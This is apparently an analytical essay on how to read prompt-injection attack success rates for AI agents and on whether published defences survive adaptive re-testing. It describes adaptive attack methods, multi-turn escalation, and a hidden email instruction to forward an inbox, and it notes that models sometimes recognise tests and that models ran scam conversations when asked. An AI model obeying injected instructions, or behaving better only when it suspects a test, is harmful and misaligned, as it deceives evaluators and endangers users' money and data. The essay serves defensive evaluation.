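An attacker can send a hundred messages to a firm's inbox, so the success rate for a single message understates the chance that at least one will succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a success rate of 0.5% per message, the chance over a hundred messages is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

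Now suppose the vendor tested 200 scenarios and got the same 0.5% because the agent always fails in one and never fails in the other 199. Repeating an attack in any of the 199 achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds the remaining scenario succeeds on every try. Although the published figure is the same in both cases, the firm needs different protection. In the first case it should limit how many messages a stranger can send, while in the second it needs the vendor to find and fix one flaw.

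Real systems seem to fall in between. Gray Swan, a firm that tests the security of AI models, attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. The slower growth suggests that some targets were easy and others held out however often the attacker tried. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface show the same pattern, with 17.8% after one try and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1%, which is still little reassurance for anyone with a payment system.

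The number of tries to assume depends on what each one costs. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run marketplace scams, models played both the seller and the buyer in 1,200 conversations for a total of $18.12, or about a cent and a half each. At that price, a criminal has little reason to stop at one. A real product, however, can block a sender after the third suspicious message, and a laboratory test that allows a hundred tries without blocking doesn't measure that protection. A vendor with such a limit could run the test with it switched on and publish the result.

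### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score the same eight attacks. The first and simplest counted any response without certain stock refusal phrases as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that scored whether each response was specific and convincing. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the first judge counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the language model 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

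When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor any help. The language model wasn't always the stricter judge, since it counted 56 successes in 150 for the fictional attack, where the classifier counted none. The researchers hadn't validated the language model's judgements in this setting, so the 2.7% figure may not be accurate.

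Even a fairly accurate judge distorts low rates. The formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues give, is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, and the true attack success rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the measured successes are false positives. If the vendor then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 2.4%, so the improvement looks much smaller than it is.

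Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true success rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. But a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate considerably. With a measured rate of 2.9%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% implies a true rate of about 1.6%, while a false-positive rate of 2.5% implies about 0.4%. To measure a 2% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point, the vendor would have to check the judge against roughly 3,000 failed attacks labelled by hand.

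Repetition makes this much worse. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of a harmless model's responses at random, then after 100 responses to each request it would have flagged at least one response for 87% of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues asked an older Llama model each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. Their automated judges' rates were 100%, 80% and 50%, while one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The model really was unsafe under repetition, but the highest automated rate was more than double the researcher's estimate.

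A judge's errors can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge mostly mistakes failed attacks for successes with the first model and successes for failures with the second. They also mention a real case in which two judges frequently mistook the older Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones.

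In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged several of these problems in *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations based on its own experience. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that AI judges may favour longer responses or models made by the same company, and may pass a harmful response because it includes a warning. The company recommends checking the judges against human experts.

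Testers of an inbox agent can often avoid the problem by using a short program to check whether the agent sent the payment or forwarded the file. When a vendor reports a rate for an agent, it's worth asking whether the judge checked what the agent did or what it wrote.

### Three published figures that can't be ranked

In spring 2026 VentureBeat compared what the large developers had disclosed about prompt injection. Google had published no rate for Gemini 3, only a statement that resistance had increased. The others had published these figures:

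| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
| Figure | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | 0.963, down from 0.998 for the previous model | 17.6% without the defence, 1.75% with it |
| What it measures | Share of tries that succeeded | Robustness score, where higher is better | Attack success rate |
| Surface | Web browser | Connectors (links to outside services) | Tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark |
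| Attacks | Adapted by professional testers | Already known | From the benchmark |

These figures can't be meaningfully ranked, because their estimands differ in nearly every respect that Chouldechova and colleagues list. If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that GPT-5.5 resisted, 3.7% succeeded, which puts OpenAI last, behind Anthropic at 0.5% and Meta at 1.75%. Using the figures without safeguards reverses the order, putting OpenAI first and Anthropic last.

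An attack success rate depends most on who the attackers are. Anthropic hired professionals who adapted their attacks to the model's responses, while OpenAI used attacks it already knew about. People who re-tested published defences have found that a defence can do very well against familiar attacks and badly once somebody adjusts to it. The two documents don't show how GPT-5.5 would have done against Anthropic's testers. It might have failed far more than 3.7% of the time, or it might have done better than Opus 4.8.

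The three companies also tested different things. Anthropic's lower figure is for its browser products with every safeguard on, and Meta's is for two protective programs that a customer could put around a model. The percentage reductions (98% for Anthropic, 90% for Meta) aren't comparable either, because how much a defence can reduce the success rate depends on which attacks it was tested against and which ones the model would have resisted anyway.

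The two figures for Opus 4.8 come from the same set of 129 web environments, so the difference between them is decent evidence that the safeguards work. This is close to what Herley asked for, a comparison with and without the measure under a stated condition. But the 0.5% is only as informative as the 31.5% if the testers had a real chance to adapt to the safeguards as well as to the model.

The 0.5% also represents only six or seven successes in 1,290 tries, ten in each of 129 environments. They could all have happened in one environment, which would be 0.8% of the environments, or in seven, which would be 5.4%. Anthropic's card also gives rates per environment, which a buyer needs to tell whether attacks succeeded repeatedly in one environment or occasionally in several. The safeguarded rate fell to zero when the testers turned off the model's extended reasoning, but with so few successes,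 one or two environments could account for the change.

The 0.5% also doesn't apply to other products that use the model. VentureBeat points out that it covers Claude in Chrome and Cowork, Anthropic's own applications, and that businesses that build on the model through its programming interface don't get those safeguards. If the office manager's inbox agent comes from a smaller firm that uses Opus 4.8, the firm can't quote the 0.5% for its product. The 31.5% doesn't apply to her agent either, because that figure is for a browser.

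OpenAI's score is most useful when compared with its predecessor's. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the drop from 0.998 to 0.963 means that failures rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card didn't describe the drop as a regression. Meta's figures show that its two programs stop most of the attacks in one public collection. Anyone building a defence can study that collection first, so it is a fairly easy test in Mayo's sense.

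Even two figures from the same company may not be comparable. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones, compared with 31.5% and 0.5% in the later test. The earlier test gave an automated attacker 100 attempts per environment, so the roughly fourfold rise without safeguards may come entirely from a better attacker rather than a more vulnerable model. Each bar in the earlier chart also represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which is only about 22 to 32 environments if the attacker used all 100 attempts every time.

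### What a rate of zero means

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and its system card lists resistance to prompt injection as the area of agent safety that improved most over Opus 4.8. In the browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal. It is one compared with 31.5%, but if the new figure was measured with safeguards on, they account for part of the difference.

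Zero successful attacks in a test don't imply a zero probability of success. If attacks had a 2.3% chance of succeeding in each scenario, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent scenarios, since 0.977^129 is roughly 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 2.3%, which is close to three divided by the number of scenarios. The result rules out a success rate of 10% pretty convincingly, but it is consistent with both one in a hundred and one in a million.

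Counting every try separately would make the bound too small. Ten tries in each of the 129 scenarios would give 1,290 tries and a bound of 0.23%, but tries in the same scenario are so similar that ten of them don't provide ten times the evidence. If some of the scenarios share a design, even the 2.3% bound from counting scenarios is too optimistic.

The bound also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will do, and nobody can draw such a sample. The number of scenarios is the same as for Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic reused them. Reuse would make the comparison between the two models cleaner, but it would also mean that Anthropic knew where Opus 4.8 had failed when it finished Opus 5. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)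 that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings.

Another test of the same model supports this caution. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's general prompt injection benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. That is a clear improvement, but some attacks still succeeded. This result is compatible with the zero rate in the browser test, and it is probably the better guide for an inbox agent, if only because the benchmark isn't specific to browsers.

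Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and buyers shouldn't assume that Opus 5's results apply to any of these models, including Opus 5.5. Newer models are sometimes worse. GPT-5.5 scored below the model it replaced, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding tests. Buyers need separate figures for each new model, measured on the surface they will use.

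### Single messages and whole conversations

In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message and the judge scores the response. In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues, so the attacker can react to a refusal or approach the goal gradually. Anthropic argues in its November paper that single-turn tests miss a lot. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the paper's explanation that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and that a model may handle the first message properly but not the fifth.

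Kumari describes an example from the paper in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user, so the conversation can develop differently each time, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

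Testing with a simulated user over several turns is more realistic than using a list of fixed questions, but it measures a different quantity. A model that fails independently on 1% of turns will fail in nearly 10% of ten-turn conversations, even if the attacker never escalates. A multi-turn rate is therefore comparable only with other rates for conversations of similar length, and the skill of the simulated user becomes part of the threat model. Cisco tested the same models with both methods and got a different ranking from each.

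Another weakness of simulations is that the tested model may notice it is in one. In the marketplace-scam study, the researchers could read the models' reasoning in 934 conversations, and in 90 of them the model recognised that it might be in a test, with placeholder email addresses among the clues. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate is too low. Since this recognition appeared in only about one conversation in ten, it couldn't overturn a large difference in rates, but it could easily produce a small one.

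For the inbox agent, a single hostile newsletter resembles a single-turn test. A vendor who ran only that kind of test has no evidence about how the agent would handle a stranger who corresponds with it for a week before mentioning an invoice, which is closer to a multi-turn test.

### Why the rate needs other numbers beside it

An agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero. Any vendor can improve its figures with a milder version of this, because the easiest way to stop more attacks is to block more content, whether or not it is malicious.

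Anthropic argues in its paper that a model that declines every question about suicide would score well on a test that counted refusals, yet would fail a person in crisis who needed sympathy and directions to human help. The company recommends measuring both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, it asks outside researchers to do the same.

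Counting refusals can also mislead in the other direction. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, eight of ten current models carried out the conversational part of an advance-fee scam when asked to, and recognising the scam didn't reliably stop them. Sonnet, GPT and Opus all refused rarely, so a refusal rate would have rated them about the same. *I Do Intend to Deliver* recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money instead. By that measure, the most useful behaviour in the study came from Meta's Muse, which sometimes warned the buyer directly.

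For a filter, the number to ask for is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks. If the firm gets 300 emails a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, that is three a day, one of which might be a customer's order. If one email in 10,000 is hostile and the filter catches 90% of those, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it stops. Staff will learn to release blocked messages without reading them, so the attack success rate at the firm will be higher than the one measured for the filter.

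Lost usefulness is harder to see. A defence might cause an agent to abandon long tasks, misread attachments or ask for help so often that people stop using it. A vendor can measure this by giving the agent the same ordinary tasks with the defence on and off, and reporting how many it completes in each case. Without those results, even a real fall in the attack success rate is hard to interpret, because an agent that can no longer finish the user's work probably can't finish the attacker's either. If the defence cuts successful attacks from 10% to 5% and completed tasks from 80% to 40%, it may simply have made the agent half as capable, and running the agent without the defence for half the day would give much the same protection.

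## Do published defences hold up when others test them?

Most published defences don't hold up when skilled testers set out to beat them specifically. Developers who report that almost no attacks succeed have often tried only a fixed set of attacks, or an attack program designed for something else. Other researchers who later tried to break the same defences have usually succeeded. This pattern began years before anyone sold a filter for AI agents that handle email.

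### Why a static test flatters a defence

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence. Suppose a vendor collects 1,000 hostile emails that have fooled other agents, and its filter stops 990 of them. This result is useful because many criminals copy old attacks. But even if the filter's makers hadn't studied those emails beforehand, the test leaves out attacks written to get past this particular filter. A criminal who wants the office manager's money can buy the filter, try drafts on it until one gets through, and send that one to the firm.

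In an adaptive test, the tester may attack the defence as a criminal would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model.

The demand that testers know how a defence works goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole design. Many AI defences have nothing like a key to replace, so a filter that depends on secrecy may stop working permanently once somebody learns how it works.

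The tester also needs a realistic budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the full budget. And the tester must be free to drop an approach that isn't working. A well-known attack program run unchanged against a new defence only searches for weaknesses in the way that suited some earlier target, so the test may be less rigorous than the automated search makes it look.

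### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

Researchers found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it, and dozens of papers proposed defences. Athalye and colleagues tested nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018, and whose inventors claimed they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Six failed completely and one failed partly.

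The seven defences shared a flaw. The standard attack calculates which small changes to an image make the classifier less accurate and applies them step by step. These defences disrupted that calculation without removing the underlying errors, so the attack failed and the classifiers looked robust. One team's classifier was still right on 32.8% of images under the strongest attack the team tried, and the team dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to carry out the stronger attack, which reduced accuracy to zero.

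The testers couldn't show that the other two defences, which both trained the classifier on attacks, gave less protection than claimed. One had claimed only modest protection, because its inventors had attacked it properly themselves.

Inventors responded to the criticism by running more adaptive tests. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team re-tested thirteen recent defences from the top conferences and got round every one with well-known tools. Inventors had commonly reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's team contacted all the inventors before submitting the paper. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

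### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported much the same for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They re-tested twelve defences, which relied on extra instructions to the model, special training, separate filters, or a hidden check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the inventors of most had reported success rates near zero.

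The cleanest comparisons come from AgentDojo, the public benchmark behind the LlamaFirewall figures, because the defence and the kind of task stayed the same while the attacker changed. Two defences that work by adding instructions let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones.

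The results also suggest how much each requirement of an adaptive test matters. Against MELON, which relies on a hidden check, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time when it knew the design. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a public competition collectively broke every case. A defence that withstands an automated test may therefore still fail against human attackers. Attacks on PIGuard, a filter, succeeded 71% of the time, somewhat less often than attacks on most of the other defences, but the team warns against ranking the defences by these numbers because it tested them on different benchmarks.

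Two separate teams have found at least one of the twelve failures. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites Schwinn and Geisler, who had also reached 100% with a different kind of attack.

Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on this paper alongside academics and people from smaller organisations. One of the filters they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. Chawin Sitawarin, who worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, had helped to invent StruQ, another of the twelve defences, and Sander Schulhoff had published one of the two that add instructions. A reader who discounted everything by developers' employees would therefore miss some of the most critical evidence available. It still matters who a result hurts, and this paper hurt OpenAI and Anthropic less than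 it might have because none of the twelve defences came from either company.

### Effectiveness and usefulness

A defence can also fail by making the model worse at its job, which Nasr and colleagues mostly left aside. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (May 2025), Jia, Shao and colleagues had argued for judging every defence on both its effectiveness against many attacks, existing and adaptive, and the model's general usefulness. By general usefulness they meant that the model should still do the wide range of tasks it could do before.

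Researchers re-tested five defences. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. Instruction Hierarchy, which OpenAI used in GPT-4o mini, trains a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. Attention Tracker and Meta's PromptGuard are detectors that try to flag contaminated text.

The StruQ and SecAlign papers reported that their training preserved usefulness. An AI judge compared the models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the defended and undefended models won about equally often. Jia and colleagues point out that two models can do equally well against a weak opponent and still differ a lot, so they compared the defended models directly with the undefended one. Equally good models would each win about half the time, but the StruQ model won 21.6% of the time and the SecAlign model 36.4%.

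They also scored the models on tasks with known answers. The table gives the results for versions built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The attack rows show how well each version performed the attacker's task, from 0 to 1, so a lower score is safer.

| | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on seven language tasks | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Usefulness on exam questions | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
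| Existing hand-written attack | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Existing computer-optimised attack | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Optimised attack adapted to the defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

SecAlign did very well against hand-written attacks, but it cut the model's usefulness score by about a quarter on both sets of tasks. A buyer who looked at only one of these results would misjudge it.

But the loss depended heavily on the starting model. When Jia and colleagues tested versions built on plain Llama-3-8B, which Meta hadn't yet trained to follow instructions, the defended models won about half of their comparisons and lost only three to five points on the scored tasks. Chance could account for some of that loss, since the exam set has only 200 questions. The inventors' claim was roughly right for one model and badly wrong for another, which is a good reason to ask for usefulness results on the model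 one intends to run.

The attack results of the inventors and of Jia and colleagues probably differ partly because the inventors tested mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase, whereas Jia and colleagues used many different tasks. But the optimised attacks took so much computing that Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 cases for the language tasks and 25 for the exam questions. The adapted hand-written attack did slightly worse against SecAlign than the original, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.06. Adapting an attack doesn't always make it stronger, and a weak adaptive test can also make a defence look better than it is.

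GPT-4o mini had no obvious problem with usefulness, but an existing hand-written attack scored 0.68 on the language tasks and 0.75 on the exam questions. Jia and colleagues conclude that Instruction Hierarchy isn't effective. But they had no version of GPT-4o mini without Instruction Hierarchy training to compare it with, so they could show that the model remained easy to fool but not whether the training helped.

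The detectors had scored well on a common measure called AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random hostile text a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. PromptGuard's AUC was 0.92 on the language tasks. But a detector in use flags every text scoring above a cut-off, and PromptGuard flagged 89% of the clean texts. At that rate, the firm's 300 emails a day would produce 267 false alarms, though business email may differ from the benchmark's texts. Attention Tracker had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the exam questions but missed 69% of the hostile texts there, and it missed all of them when tested against an attack adapted to it.

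Jia and colleagues also have a stake in this subject, because five of the six had invented a detector, DataSentinel, which their paper describes but doesn't re-test. Nasr and colleagues re-tested it five months later and bypassed it in every case.

Other defences have side effects too. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 studies and tested nine jailbreak defences. It found that defences could reduce performance on harmless tasks and sometimes turn a safe answer into a harmful one.

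### What peer review checked

StruQ had passed peer review at USENIX Security and DataSentinel at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, two of the most selective conferences in the field. Jia and colleagues cited SecAlign, Instruction Hierarchy and Attention Tracker as preprints, which anyone can post without review, and PromptGuard from Meta's own documentation. In the image research, all nine defences from 2018 and all thirteen from 2020 had passed peer review.

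Reviewers can check a paper's reasoning and comparisons, and ask for an adaptive test if it has none. But they seldom repeat even the existing experiments, and breaking a defence takes much more work. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its source code, formed hypotheses about where the defence might fail, and then built and revised an attack. A volunteer with several papers to review won't normally do this. Tramèr's team took acceptance to mean that independent reviewers had found a defence "interesting and sound". That is about right, but such a defence can still fail the first time somebody seriously attacks it.

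Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that inventors of defences could test them incorrectly even when they tried to follow the published guidelines. They judged that the value of a new defence was very hard to assess without an independent test.

Defences for language models are even harder to review than defences for image models, where everyone could agree on what counted as a small change and a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that there is no comparable agreement for language models on what counts as a harmful answer or what an attacker may type. They add that closed models change without notice, so a later team may be testing a different system. They also warn that a defence may get a misleading, almost perfect score if it filters the model's output with a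 program similar to the one that judges whether attacks succeed, because both programs miss the same attacks.

An adaptive test would also miss some errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail that showed a significant benefit under three of four conditions, or under none, depending on which text the researchers gave it during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same each time, so a stronger attacker wouldn't have exposed the problem.

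### Objections to the re-tests

Researchers could make any field look bad by testing only its weakest defences. Athalye and colleagues largely avoided this by taking every ICLR 2018 defence that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, apart from two with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that a top conference had accepted and that each illustrated a different idea, and they reported every defence they had initially selected. Nasr and colleagues were less systematic in October 2025, choosing a variety of well-known defences rather than a random sample. Failed attempts to break a defence are also probably harder to publish than successful ones, though a few do appear. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, reports preliminary results in which a defence outside the model kept the attack success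 rate below 5%.

A related complaint is that re-testers hold defences to a standard their inventors never claimed to meet. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) concedes that its own re-tests are harder than the originals and calls them "not a correction of the original papers". The complaint seems fair when the inventor claimed only to stop known attacks. But Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model in its own paper, so a defence that failed did not do what its inventors had claimed. The distinction matters less to a buyer, because real attackers won't keep to a paper's threat model.

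Nasr and colleagues assumed a large budget, and many people also object that no real attacker has unlimited time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues said they were asking whether a defence could be broken rather than how hard it was. They also gave the automated attacker each filter's confidence score, which a stranger writing to the firm's inbox wouldn't see, so their numbers for filters are probably too pessimistic for this case. However, the people in the competition beat the filters too, with only limited information and feedback.

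Attackers also don't always need many attempts or much time. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, ran an attack that revises itself after each failure. In a question-answering test, the attack needed fewer than two rounds on average against six of seven defences, and between four and five against the seventh. An attack took about eight seconds.

The best objection, I think a sensible buyer would say, is that a

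 defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Locks work this way. *TRACE* (2026) offers a way to measure the benefit, by dividing the attacker's average spending per target by the success rate:

cost per success = average spending per target ÷ attack success rate

Suppose criminals spend £2 per target and succeed 80% of the time, so each success costs them £2.50. If a filter makes them spend £10 per target and cuts their success rate to 10%, each success costs £100, or forty times as much. That would make a scheme that earns £5 per victim unprofitable, but it would not deter an attack on a firm whose agent can approve a £20,000 invoice. These figures also apply only if the criminals start afresh with each target. If one message gets past the same filter at every firm that uses it, they pay to find it only once.

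Athalye and colleagues are stricter, writing that if an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, the slower one is no more robust. That is right for a nine-second difference, but their rule would be too harsh for a defence that made attacks take a thousand times as much effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a broader defence. The office manager could reasonably buy a filter for that purpose if the price and the false alarms are tolerable and she doesn't give the agent more authority because of it.

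### What failure rate to expect

Across the re-tests of 2018, 2020 and October 2025, researchers got past 32 of 34 defences, at least in part. The thirteen that Tramèr tested weren't a random sample, and "failure" covers everything from a partial loss to a total collapse, so these results don't mean that any given defence has a 94% chance of being worthless. Even if the thirteen had been a random sample, their all failing would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 79%.

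Croce and Hein ran one standard set of automated attacks on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. All but one or two were less robust than their inventors had reported, but only 13 fell more than ten percentage points short of the reported figure. The attacks weren't tailored to each defence, so 13 is a minimum. Image researchers already had a training method that survived re-testing, and many later defences built on it, whereas inventors of language-model defences had less to build on in 2025. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says "the recurring observation" across the kinds of defence it covers is that they remain vulnerable under adaptive testing.

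When a defence relies on instructions, training or filtering, and only its inventors have tested it, with fixed attacks, it seems reasonable to put the chance that a skilled attacker will do much better than the published attack success rate at about nine in ten. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. A published rate near zero shouldn't change the estimate much, because weak defences achieve such rates on fixed attacks almost as easily as strong ones do. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that had only near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

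An adaptive test by a defence's inventors should raise a reader's confidence only somewhat, since nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had been tested this way. Testing standards are improving again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) follows Kerckhoffs's principle and assumes that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials. It also counts a defence as falling short if the agent notices an injection but fails to finish the user's task.

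The most encouraging recent result comes from researchers whose earlier work had failed. Sizhe Chen was the first author of StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest adaptive attacks beat Meta SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They blame two features of its training, one of which was that it used only weak attacks. Their new method trains on much stronger ones. Against the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with 800 attempts per task, they report an attack success rate of 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign, and no noticeable loss of usefulness on nine benchmarks.

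The inventors produced these figures themselves, using attacks they already knew about when they designed the defence. The search adapts to the new model as it runs, so this is a far harder test than a fixed list. But Tramèr and colleagues warned about relying on attacks devised for an earlier defence, and the real test will come when an outside team designs one for this defence. Chen and colleagues have released their code, training data and model, so anyone with the skill can try.

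## Can a defence be judged by its design?

A defence can be judged partly by its design, provided that it limits what an agent can do. All twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested in October 2025 tried to make a model resist hostile text or to spot the text. Nobody can tell from a description of such a defence how often it will fail, because that depends on how a trained model responds to text that nobody has written yet. Developers of other defences assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model, so they use ordinary software outside it to restrict what the agent can do. If that software blocks payments to unknown accounts, it will block them even when an email has misled the model into attempting one.

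In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, four researchers at the security company LaunchSafe call training, instructions and filters "in-band" defences, because they work on the text that the attacker writes. Limits enforced by software outside the model are "out-of-band". The researchers compare prompt injection to an older problem, where visitors typed database commands into a web form and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input. The database could then treat the text only as data. Ordinary English has no grammar that would allow the same fix inside a language model, so commands and data have to be separated outside it.

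### Three ideas from older software

Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that drafts email replies needs permission to read messages and save drafts, but not to send or delete messages or make payments. Without permission to make payments, it can't be tricked into making one, even by an attack that nobody has invented yet.

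An agent may need different permissions for different tasks, so something has to check each action as it happens. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called such a checkpoint a reference monitor. It has to check every action, attackers must not be able to alter it, and it should be small enough to verify. For an agent, the natural place for the monitor is between the model and its tools.

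Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor of this kind. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use, such as allowing chat messages only to Alice, and Progent blocks any action that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Conventional software then checks whether each change would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval, and otherwise it takes effect automatically. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

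Progent's rules cover what the agent does, but not where its information came from. Information-flow labels record the source of each piece of data and who may see it, and they stay attached when a program copies or combines the data. A summary of a stranger's email therefore keeps the label "untrusted", and a rule can prevent untrusted data from determining who receives a payment.

Labels can easily make an agent useless, because once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards may be influenced by that email. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), reduces this problem by storing some tool results in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading them. It stores a result this way only when reading it would make the whole conversation less trusted.

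### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines these ideas. Two of its designers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also helped break the defences in the re-tests of 2020 and October 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the system's parts. Suppose the office manager writes: "Find the latest invoice from Harper Plumbing and email the amount to Dana, our bookkeeper."

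1. A "privileged" language model reads her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the amount, looks up Dana's address in the firm's contacts and sends her the amount.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the message, it labels it as coming from outside the firm.
3. A "quarantined" language model reads the message. It has no tools, and it can only return what the program asked for in the required form, in this case a sum of money. The interpreter labels the sum as untrusted too.
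4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. Dana's address came from the firm's contacts and the policy lets her see invoices, so the email goes out.

If the plumber's message includes a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the privileged model never receives it. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it can return only a sum of money. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and nothing in the message can add one.

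CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change which steps the program takes, and that untrusted data can reach a tool only where the policy allows it. If its assumptions hold, sending a hundred messages gets an attacker no closer to adding a step than sending one, which no attack success rate could establish.

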